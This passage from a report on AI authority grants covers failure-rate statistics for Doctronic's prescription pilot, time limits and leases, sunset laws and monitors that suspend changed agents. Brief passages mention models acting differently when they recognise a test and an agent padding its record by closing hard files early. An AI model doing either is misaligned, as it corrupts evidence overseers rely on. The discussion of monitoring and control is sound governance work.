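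If a system handles 250 cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.2%. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", a grantor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. The 95% means that a system with a 1.2% failure rate would still get through 250 cases without a failure about once in 20 attempts. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system's failure rate is below 1.2%, because that probability also depends on what the grantor had reason to believe beforehand.

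In the invented claims system, a failure rate of 1.2% would mean 12 wrong decisions and £240 of harm a day, while 0.1% would mean one wrong decision and £20. A clerk who rechecks 20 decisions a day needs 12.5 days to check 250 and 150 days to check 3,000. But the system's true failure rate is 1%, so it has only an 8% chance of getting 250 decisions in a row right. Most grantors will have to allow for some failures, and each failure raises the number of cases required.

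| Failures found | Cases needed for "below 1.2%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 395 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 525 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 880 | 10,500 |

Before a stage starts, the grantor should fix how many cases it will include and how many failures it will allow. If the grantor keeps extending the stage until the results so far look good, a 5% risk of being misled grows.

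Doctronic's first phase provides weaker evidence than a sample of 250 patients would, because only the renewals the AI approves will later skip prior review. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the AI approves 72% of them, there are 180 approvals. Even with no errors among those, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.7%, where an error is a renewal that neither physician would accept on the information available, not an injury. The reported record did include errors. If neither physician accepted 3% of the approvals, or about five of the 180, the upper bound is nearly 6%. The state's status page rated the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower.

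If all 1,250 cases from phases one and two are clean, the bound falls to 0.24%. But patients take the risk during phase two, because prescriptions go out before physicians review them. At a failure rate of 1.2%, about 12 of the 1,000 patients would receive a faulty renewal. Evidence accumulates slowly in phase three, when only 5–10% of renewals are checked. Getting from 1,250 checked cases to 3,000 takes another 1,750 checks, which would require 17,500 to 35,000 renewals.

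For rare, severe failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driverless cars would need. There were then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the public uses the cars.

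The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Showing that disastrous claims decisions happen no more than once in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions without one. At 1,000 decisions a day, a person would have to check every decision for 300 days. A limit on the size of payments is a better protection because it works whatever the failure rate is.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three is reliable only if the checked cases resemble the later ones, the system stays the same, reviewers notice its failures, and the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Any of these conditions can fail, and checking more cases of the same kind would not help.

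Doctronic's application shows how cases can be unrepresentative. It cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. An urgent-care visit starts with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often a slow change that the patient has not complained about. Even a sample of real renewals can include too few cases of some drugs. The drugs on the list fall into at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 10%. In practice, most cases will involve the common drugs, leaving almost no evidence about some of the others. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that many people return for second and third prescriptions,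 and three renewals for one patient are not three independent cases. Schedule B avoids part of this problem by counting patients rather than renewals.

Changes to the system can also invalidate earlier evidence. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, given how many escalations the physicians found overcautious. Those overcautious escalations make up about 9% of all requests and are the cases nearest the line between approval and escalation. A retuned system would approve cases like these, but the old version's clean record covers only easier ones. TechTarget reports a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a tool significantly after it is in use, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

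Reviewers may also defer to the machine. If a reviewer catches only a fraction *c* of failures, the upper bound becomes 3/(*cn*). With 250 clean reviews, the bound doubles to 2.4% if the reviewer catches half of the failures, and reaches 6% if the reviewer catches a fifth. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the approvals and 31% of the escalations, so they weren't agreeing with everything, but it is not known whether they caught the errors that mattered. A grantor can estimate *c* by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find. Reviewers are less likely to follow the AI's recommendation if they decide before seeing it.

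A system may also be more careful in a test than at work if it recognises the test. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. Phase one reduces this risk because its patients are real, unless something in the system's instructions reveals that a physician will check the result. Patients, like claimants, may also change what they say once they learn that no physician reads the answers. Some evidence from one stage therefore never applies to the next, and the grantor has to collect it again under the new conditions, in small numbers at first.

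### Older ladders for drivers and doctors

Graduated driver licensing is the best-studied way of widening authority in stages. A learner drives with an experienced adult, then drives alone but not late at night or with several young passengers, and finally receives a full licence. New Zealand adopted the first full scheme in 1987, and American states followed in the 1990s. A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that crash rates among 16-year-olds fell by a median of about 15% in the first year.

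The longer record is less favourable. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared American states over two decades. The strongest schemes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. This may be because some teenagers waited to get a licence until 18, when many states no longer applied the restrictions, and started with less practice. The rates are per person, not per mile, so part of the improvement among 16-year-olds comes from less driving.

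A restricted stage can look safe to a grantor because the AI does less, or because a person catches its mistakes, and failures may appear only at a later stage. Utah would learn little about phase three from the number of injuries in phase one, so it has to evaluate the AI's own decisions in phase one and track what happens to patients afterwards.

Medical training widens authority task by task. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide separately how much supervision a trainee needs for each "entrustable professional activity", such as admitting a patient or performing a particular operation. For each activity, the trainee moves from observing, to acting with a supervisor in the room, to acting with a supervisor nearby, to acting alone, and finally to supervising others.

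The evidence that these judgements predict safe practice is weaker than the evidence on driving. George and colleagues (2017) concluded from supervisors' ratings at 14 American programmes that some trainee surgeons were not ready to perform core operations alone by the end of training. This casts doubt on programmes that widen authority on a fixed schedule. Kendrick and colleagues (2023) compared newly qualified surgeons' earlier scores on a related set of competency ratings with complications among their patients and found no association. Ratings vary little near graduation, which makes an association hard to detect, but a high rating still doesn't prove that a surgeon's patients will do well.

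Widening authority task by task suits software well. Utah could let the system advance to phase two for cholesterol drugs while physicians kept approving blood thinners in advance. This would require a larger trial, since each class would need its own 250 patients to support its own "below 1.2%" claim, or about 2,250 patients in all. A grantor can reduce that number by advancing only the classes where a mistake does little harm.

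Supervisors also watch whether a trainee asks for help at the right time. The corresponding measure for an AI system is the share of cases it should have escalated but did not. Missed escalations can hurt patients, while overcautious ones mostly take up physicians' time. Missed escalations are also harder to count, and in phase three most of them would fall outside the 5–10% sample.

### Ladders for AI systems

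*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a general scale of five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the agent works alone while the user watches and can stop it. Doctronic's physicians are roughly approvers in phase one and observers later. The paper treats autonomy, like authority, as separate from capability because the developer chooses the level.

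They also suggest autonomy certificates, for which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its technical specification and the setting in which it works. One test would gradually reduce the human help the agent receives and record the least it needs to stay above a set accuracy. A certificate would give the grantor evidence from someone other than the vendor, which the first Utah results lacked. But an outside body needs as many test cases as anyone else, and a few hundred cannot support a claim that an agent fails only once in 10,000 cases.

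Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants medicine to license AI roughly as it licenses clinicians. He argued in Health Affairs, according to TechTarget, that as AI tools take on clinicians' work, the industry will need common standards for when the tools are ready to practise. Common standards would spare vendors from negotiating a separate test with each state. A medical exam samples only a small part of a doctor's knowledge. The public accepts this partly because doctors also complete years of supervised work, and because people who can answer one hard question can usually answer related easier ones. But language models can fail on easy cases after passing hard ones, so an AI licence would have to rely more on supervised work in the exact task.

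Utah's later pilots have stricter conditions for advancing. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla must reach 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss no "hard stop" before it can advance. A hard stop is a case in which the patient does not qualify for the drug. The state must also approve each step. HealthDay adds that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, and review those for the next 400 patients afterwards, on a weekly basis. Nolla met the medical board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

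These numbers make the decision less arbitrary, but 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 90%. The strength of the evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients ought to trigger one. If only ten of the first 100 should and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could get better evidence by running the app on a few hundred simulated patients who should not receive the drug. The definition of agreement also matters, since Doctronic would have failed a 95% gate with its 91% figure but passed with its 97% figure. A weak gate is easier to accept for Nolla's acne creams than it would be for blood thinners, because the creams carry little risk.

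Most people who widen an AI system's authority do so without any gate. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be sensible for code that a developer can test and undo. But users who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session, and those who stayed can only learn from the failures they noticed.

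## Time limits and renewal

A gate controls when an AI system gains authority, but a system that passed one last year may work badly now without anyone having noticed. An end date forces someone to review the system, because its authority ends unless someone decides to renew it. If the insurer's board forgets about a claims system whose grant ends on 31 August, undecided claims pile up from 1 September and somebody calls the board. Without an end date, the forgotten system could keep making errors that nobody notices.

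### Leases

Computers that share files face a similar problem when a network fails, because one machine cannot revoke another's permission if its message never arrives. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) propose permissions that expire automatically. They define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time.

In their example, a workstation keeps its own copy of a file so that it does not have to consult a central server at every use. The copy comes with a lease of, say, ten seconds. Until the lease ends, the workstation may use the copy without asking, and the server may not let anyone change the original unless the workstation agrees. If someone wants to change the file while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to run out, which takes at most ten seconds. The server can then safely make the change, because the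 workstation must ask again before it next uses its copy.

The Andrew file system, from the same period, instead relied on its server to notify workstations when a file changed. A workstation that missed the message could go on using an outdated copy until the next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

Short leases need not add much traffic. Gray and Cheriton estimated that on V, an experimental system at Stanford, a ten-second lease would cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what checking at every use would require. Total server traffic would be 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. These figures come from a model fitted to a short recording of one workstation's activity.

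A lease holder whose clock runs slow may keep acting after its lease has ended. When an AI system requests an action, the party that carries it out should therefore check whether the lease has expired. For example, the insurer's bank can refuse an expired token even if the claims system's clock shows that it is still valid.

Suppose the claims system's permission to pay lasts ten minutes and one of the insurer's servers keeps extending it. If that server fails, or a manager turns the extensions off, the system can make about seven more decisions before it has to stop. A short lease limits how long the system can act after someone decides to stop it, but the server extends the lease without checking whether the decisions are any good. The insurer needs a review to find failures nobody has noticed, and an end date on the grant itself makes that review hard to skip.

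### Web certificates

Website certificates are the largest working example of replacing revocation with expiry. A certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers check the certificate before opening a secure connection. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the authority revokes it and browsers detect the revocation.

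Revocation often fails, for reasons listed in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposal to the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Browsers have to query outside servers, which can be slow, unreachable or overwhelmed by the growing number of certificates. Several parties must act before a revocation protects anyone, and authorities do not always revoke the certificates they are required to revoke. A browser can read an expiry date from the certificate itself, without contacting a server. The ballot passed with 25 certificate authorities in favour and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it.

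The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* contain the resulting schedule, under which the maximum certificate lifetime is now 200 days. The last two columns are calculations based on the assumptions that a thief is equally likely to steal the key on any day, that revocation fails, and that the site uses each certificate for its full life.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft | Certificates needed a year |
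|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7.8 |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority run by ISRG, already offers much shorter lifetimes. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced certificates that last 160 hours. A thief could use a stolen key for 80 hours on average before its certificate expired, but a site would need about 55 certificates a year. According to ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, these certificates omit the addresses that browsers would use to check for revocation.

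Renewal this frequent has to be automatic, and not every site can manage that, so Let's Encrypt has kept its six-day certificates optional. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, warned that sites unable to automate might give up encrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Time limits on an AI system's authority carry a similar risk, because staff who find renewal too much trouble may give the system a permanent password instead.

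The ballot also limits how old the evidence for a renewal can be. When an authority renews a certificate, it may currently rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the web address, but the maximum age of that check will fall in stages from 398 days to 10. Without this limit, an authority could issue a new 47-day certificate based on a year-old check. The insurer would make the same mistake if it renewed its claims system every quarter based on the original test.

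### How long a term should be

A long term lets unnoticed failures continue, but a short one raises the cost of reviews. Let *T* be the term in years and *c* the cost of one review. Let *λ* be the average number of times a year that the system's performance declines and monitoring misses it, and *h* the harm per year while such a decline lasts.

Reviews cost *c*/*T* a year. A decline begins, on average, halfway through a term, so it lasts *T*/2 years until the next review and does *hT*/2 of harm. With *λ* declines a year:

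yearly cost ≈ *c*/*T* + *λhT*/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *λh*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*)

Suppose the claims system's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. It then makes 20 more wrong decisions a day, each costing £20, so the extra harm (*h*) is £400 a day, or £146,000 a year. If a review costs £2,000 and monitoring misses one decline every two years (*λ* = 0.5), the best term is about 12 weeks (0.234 years).

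| Term | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly harm from missed declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | £104,000 | £700 | £104,700 |
| 1 month | £24,000 | £3,000 | £27,000 |
| 12 weeks | £8,700 | £8,400 | £17,100 |
| 6 months | £4,000 | £18,300 | £22,300 |
| 1 year | £2,000 | £36,500 | £38,500 |

The insurer can reasonably start by guessing the inputs and revise them later, because a term twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more. The best term depends on the square root of *λ*, so the insurer would have to misjudge *λ* by a factor of four to choose a term that far off.

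The calculation so far assumes that a review catches every decline. If each review catches one with probability *q*, the average decline lasts *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) instead of *T*/2. If reviews catch half of the declines, the average decline lasts three times as long. The best term shrinks by a factor of √3, to about 7 weeks, and the lowest achievable annual cost rises to about £29,600. Making the reviews fully reliable would be worth up to £12,500 a year to the insurer, on top of the £2,000 it already spends on each review.

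The formula also assumes that declines arrive at random and at a steady rate, that harm begins at once and stays constant, and that the insurer fixes the problem as soon as a review finds it. For imperfect reviews, it optimistically assumes that a decline missed at one review has the same chance of being detected at the next. A reviewer who never looks at home claims will miss a problem with them every time, however short the term. The formula also doesn't work when one failure can do irreversible damage, since that damage may occur in the first hour of any term.

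The harm in the formula includes what claimants lose. An insurer that bears only a quarter of the harm and considers only its own costs will choose a term of about 24 weeks. This is an argument for letting a regulator set the maximum term.

### What sunset laws have achieved

American states have tried putting time limits on whole government agencies. Under a sunset law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Baugus and Bose report in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that terms typically run from four to twelve years.

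Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* describes the procedure. A state agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff review it for three to eight months, starting with whether the state still needs it. After a public hearing, the commission makes recommendations. The legislature must normally pass a bill for the agency to survive, usually for another 12 years.

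The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equivalent to 7% of reviews, and abolished another 54 (9%) while moving or merging their functions. The share of agencies that closed is probably higher, because many agencies have been reviewed several times and a few, such as river authorities, cannot be abolished this way. Abolishing an agency doesn't always end its activity. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to another department.

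The reviews have most of their effect by changing agencies that survive. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue. It has an interest in reporting good results, though its figures for abolished agencies are easier to check than the savings.

Elsewhere the results were weaker. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) reports that 36 states adopted sunset laws and 12 later suspended or repealed them. Most of those 12 had part-time legislators with little professional staff. States had ended more than 325 public bodies by 1989, but Florida, which closed 90, also created 104 new ones. Alabama's legislature scheduled votes on far more agencies than it could seriously examine. South Carolina carried out 117 reviews in 20 years. According to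 the Center for Effective Government, its auditors recommended closing 15 agencies or programmes, but the state closed two minor agencies and judged the audits too expensive for such low returns.

Economists have reached more favourable conclusions. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all fifty states and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did. This does not show that the states removed the right rules. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a study he wrote with Jones, which associates adopting sunset laws with a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it shrinks considerably when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states. A more useful finding is that the gains taper off after about five years.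 Quandt suggests that early reviews eliminate the weakest programmes and that agencies then learn how to survive the process.

### Renewal by routine

A low refusal rate can mean that most grants deserve renewal or that nobody reviews them closely. Renewal has become routine under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency declared under the Act ends after a year unless the president gives notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times since.

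The US president both uses emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, and can renew them by giving notice, without evidence that they are still achieving anything. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto its resolution, as President Trump did twice in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. A grant of authority to an AI system would have the same weakness if a claims department that saves money by using the system could renew the grant with a one-line email.

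The European Commission can grant a conditional marketing authorisation to a medicine that meets a serious unmet need before the evidence is complete, if the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of approving it on incomplete data. The authorisation lasts one year and is renewable. The company must carry out specified studies and apply for each renewal at least six months before the authorisation expires, with a report on its progress. The European Medicines Agency then reassesses whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. When the evidence is complete, the Commission can convert the authorisation into a standard one.

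The agency's report on the scheme's first ten years covers 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard after an average of four years, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The Commission had not revoked or suspended any. This record could reflect careful selection or reluctance to remove medicines that patients were already taking. Later refusals show that renewal isn't automatic. In 2024, for example, the Commission declined to renew Blenrep, a treatment for multiple myeloma, after a follow-up trial failed to confirm its benefit.

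The insurer can use its estimate of *λ* to check whether renewal has become routine. With one missed decline every two years and a 12-week term, about one review in nine should find a problem. Twenty reviews take more than four and a half years, and the chance that none of them finds a problem is only about 10%. If that happens, either the system is more stable than the insurer assumed, and the insurer can lengthen the term, or the reviews are missing problems. Planting errors and seeing whether the reviews catch them would help show which explanation is right.

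### Accidental lapse

Expiry can also end an arrangement that almost everyone wants to keep. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and with each other. The law was set to expire on 30 September 2025. Months earlier, a Democratic and a Republican senator had proposed a ten-year extension, and a temporary spending bill included a short extension. Congress failed to agree on the spending bill, so the protections lapsed the night the government shut down.

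The lapse lasted about six weeks. Companies could still share information, but their lawyers had more reason to object. In November Congress revived the law until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. The protections end then unless Congress extends them again. Repeated short extensions give companies little basis for long-term sharing agreements, and none of the extensions required a review of whether the law worked.

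When authority is about to lapse, anyone who can block its renewal also gains bargaining power. In its 2017 session, the Texas legislature reviewed 24 bodies and passed 17 sunset bills, according to the Texas Comptroller. It did not extend the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor refused to let the Senate extend the board unless the House passed unrelated bills, and the board survived only because the governor called a special session. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that must-pass bills let special interests expand government instead of making it more efficient.

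An accidental lapse is less dangerous if a warning goes out well before the end date and the work can continue without the expired authority. Texas lets an abolished agency keep its full powers for a year while it winds down. That suits an agency with staff and property, but it would be a poor rule for a claims system that might be failing. When the system's authority expires, the insurer could instead let it keep recommending decisions and have people make them. The insurer would then need enough claims handlers to cope for the few days or weeks that a late renewal takes.

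### When an application keeps a licence alive

American administrative law can keep a licence in force past its end date. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity submits a timely and sufficient renewal application under the agency's rules, the licence does not expire until the agency makes a final decision on the application.

The rule protects a company that has done everything right from losing its livelihood because an agency has a backlog. But it also lets the activity continue for as long as the agency does nothing, which is the default that expiry was meant to reverse. The original licence for the second reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear power plant north of New York City, was due to expire in September 2013. The owner had applied for renewal in 2007, and the reactor kept running lawfully until the Nuclear Regulatory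 Commission renewed the licence in September 2018.

The EU has a similar rule for conditional authorisations, which also protects patients from losing a medicine while officials deliberate. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewing Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. The company asked for a re-examination, and the Commission later sent the matter back to the experts. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, so a one-year authorisation lasted about 18 months beyond the first negative recommendation.

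If a federal regulator licensed the claims system for 12 weeks at a time and took six months to decide on a renewal, each licence would last up to 38 weeks. At a 3% error rate, the extra six months would add £73,000 of harm. The rule that keeps a licence in force while a renewal application is pending does not apply to an insurer's own board, which can let the system's authority end. A regulator has less freedom, but its rules define a sufficient application, so it can require recent error rates and an independent recheck of decisions before an application extends the licence. It can also ask for applications earlier, although the evidence will then be older by the time the term ends. Congress could exempt AI licences from the rule, or let a pending application preserve only part of the authority, such as authority over claims below £100.

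## Whether authority survives a change to the system

An end date limits how long a system can go without review, but the system may change the day after a renewal. An AI agent can keep its account, credentials and spending limit while its operator replaces the model, rewrites the instructions, adds to the memory or connects new tools. Suppose the insurer's board renews the claims system's authority for 12 weeks, and the supplier replaces the underlying model at the end of week two. For the remaining ten weeks, the system would operate under authority based on tests of the old model.

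Wee, an independent researcher on AI governance, gives an example in a 2026 article. A company lets a purchasing agent place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first, the agent checks a live register of suppliers immediately before each order. An update meant to reduce delays then makes it rely on the approval status stored when each supplier signed up. The update passes technical review. Months later, a supplier fails a due-diligence check and the company removes it from the register, but the agent still places a £40,000 order with that supplier.

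The order was under the limit and came from the right account. But the company had set the limit assuming that the agent would check the register, and it no longer did. Wee distinguishes two reviews in which someone could have noticed this. In a release review, engineers decide whether a change is fit to deploy. In a mandate review, the business decides how much discretion it still wants the system to have. Different people usually carry out these reviews, so a company can approve many releases without anyone reconsidering the grant.

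Standards can also slip if engineers judge each release mainly against the one before. If the insurer accepts any release whose error rate is no more than 0.2 percentage points above its predecessor's, ten releases can raise the claims system's error rate from 1% to 3% even though each one passes. The extra errors would cost £400 a day. If engineers applied the same limit but compared each release with the version the board had approved, they would reject the second release.

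Wee recommends a written record of the system's purpose, its limits, the safeguards that enforce those limits and the changes the business already expects. The record also names an owner, usually the budget holder, and the version the business approved. Any change that affects a listed safeguard goes to the owner before release, but a security patch doesn't have to. This would have worked in the purchasing example only if someone had listed the live check as a safeguard. Engineers often build in checks that managers rely on without knowing it, and those are easy to leave off the list.

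### The analogy with agency law

Under American common law, a human agent can lose authority when circumstances change, even if nobody revokes it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises this law in its restatements. Under section 3.09 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent loses its actual authority once events should lead it to conclude that the principal, the person it acts for, would no longer agree to its acting. If a factory burns down, for example, the employee who buys its raw materials should stop ordering even if nobody tells them to. An explicit revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it.

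Section 3.09 depends on an agent that can notice the change and draw the right conclusion. The purchasing agent had no reason to stop, because the update had changed the procedure that would have revealed the problem. Unlike the fire, which leaves the factory's buyer the same person, an update can also alter the agent's own judgement.

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, goes further in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). As Wee reports, she argues that agentic AI is an instrumentality, or tool, and not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement's definition of agency supports her because it requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other to consent, which software cannot do. In *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (2025), DeMott and Tan add that agency is always a fiduciary relationship, in which the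 agent owes the principal loyalty, and software cannot owe a duty.

If DeMott is right, section 3.09 never ends a software system's authority, because the system has no legal authority. The company is using a tool, and agency law doesn't require it to stop when the tool changes. Wee accepts that the section doesn't apply directly and uses it only as an analogy, to argue that someone must decide whether a grant continues when a condition behind it disappears. A grantor that wants authority to lapse after a change therefore has to write that into the grant.

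Giving AI systems a legal identity would not solve this problem either. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and make contracts in its own name. This would help a court identify who must pay for a bad decision. But an A-corp could replace every model it uses and remain the same company, so its continued existence would not show that granting it authority still made sense.

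### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to a device, which delays improvements to software that could benefit from new data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device.

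1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends a "limited number" of specific changes, according to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*. One might be to retrain the program on scans from a third make of scanner.
2. For each change, the manufacturer writes a protocol. It covers how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and distribute the update, as the National Law Review explains. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the protocol includes acceptance criteria set in advance. The new version might have to find 95% of strokes on the new scanner and do no worse than before on the other two.
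3. The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The manufacturer later makes a change and runs the test. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer may make only the listed changes, and only in the way the plan describes. If it retrains the program on the third scanner but skips the test, it is outside the plan. A significant change needs a new submission if the plan does not list it or the new version fails the plan's acceptance criteria (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The device must also keep its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan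 to make the program recommend treatment. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans under all three of its main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk devices.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule, which Wee compares with her own proposal. A high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that its provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

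These plans suit a device with a narrow task and a known right answer for each test case. They also depend on the manufacturer controlling the changes. An insurer that rents its model over the internet may not know when the supplier replaces it. To apply a list of permitted changes, the insurer needs a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice before the supplier changes it.

### Authorization continuity

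The same question arises for software agents that change during a task. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use the term "authorization continuity" for whether an existing grant of authority remains valid after the agent or its setting changes. Their model separates this from how much authority the agent should have.

Each grant fixes a ceiling and a transition envelope, and the agent can alter neither. The envelope lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. If any other kind occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, however small that action is. If *R* is the authority proposed for the agent at some moment and *B* is the ceiling, its effective authority is:

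*P* = *R* ∩ *B*

The agent's effective authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only when the agent meets conditions stated in the grant. If the claims system has a £500 ceiling and currently decides claims up to £200, a good record could raise that limit to £500, but raising it to £600 would require a new grant. The purchasing agent's £40,000 order was below its ceiling, but a sensible envelope would not have covered operation without the live supplier check. A monitor that detected the loss of that check would therefore have suspended the grant months before the order.

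Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling if certain assumptions hold. The proof is a chain of subsets:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The monitor enforces the middle link by refusing any request outside the agent's effective authority, and the formula for *P* guarantees the last link. The first link is the hardest to secure, because an updated tool may do more than the request implies. For example, a payment tool might start enrolling each payee for automatic monthly payments, so that the monitor approves one payment and the tool causes several. The proof also assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor and that the agent cannot modify the monitor.

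An agent's good record is weak evidence for widening its authority if the agent helped produce that record. For example, a claims system that closes difficult files early would have fewer recorded errors. Zhang and Zhang accept such evidence for deciding how much authority to use below the ceiling, but not for raising the ceiling. They would require evidence the agent cannot produce, such as an independent audit, before treating a limit below the ceiling as secure.

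They identify six overlapping kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. The middle column applies them to the claims system.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier releases a new model | Test again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Tools and access | The system gains access to bank records | Recalculate what it can do, then narrow its authority or request a limited new grant |
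| Delegation | A new program assesses photographs | Give that program less authority and tie it to the subtask |
| Task or phase | The system moves from drafting letters to sending them | Set separate authority for each phase |
| Trusted information | The system saves a claimant's email as a standing instruction | Record where it came from and review it before any serious action |
| Enforcement | An update disables the payment log | Stop, and let only someone outside the agent change the controls |

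A change of phase is easy to miss because the consequences of a mistake can grow while the model and tools stay the same. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often grants go out of date in practice or how often their monitor would suspend an agent after a harmless change. An operator that had to restart its agents every few hours might well widen the envelope until it excluded very little.

### Three rules compared

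A grantor can end authority after any change, only after changes it did not approve in advance, or only after a measured fall in performance. The table compares these rules for the claims system, at the earlier cost of £2,000 a review, and for Wee's purchasing agent.

| What ends authority | Weekly model updates | Learning from every claim | Loss of the live supplier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 52 reviews a year, costing £104,000 | Authority ends after the first claim | Authority ends at once |
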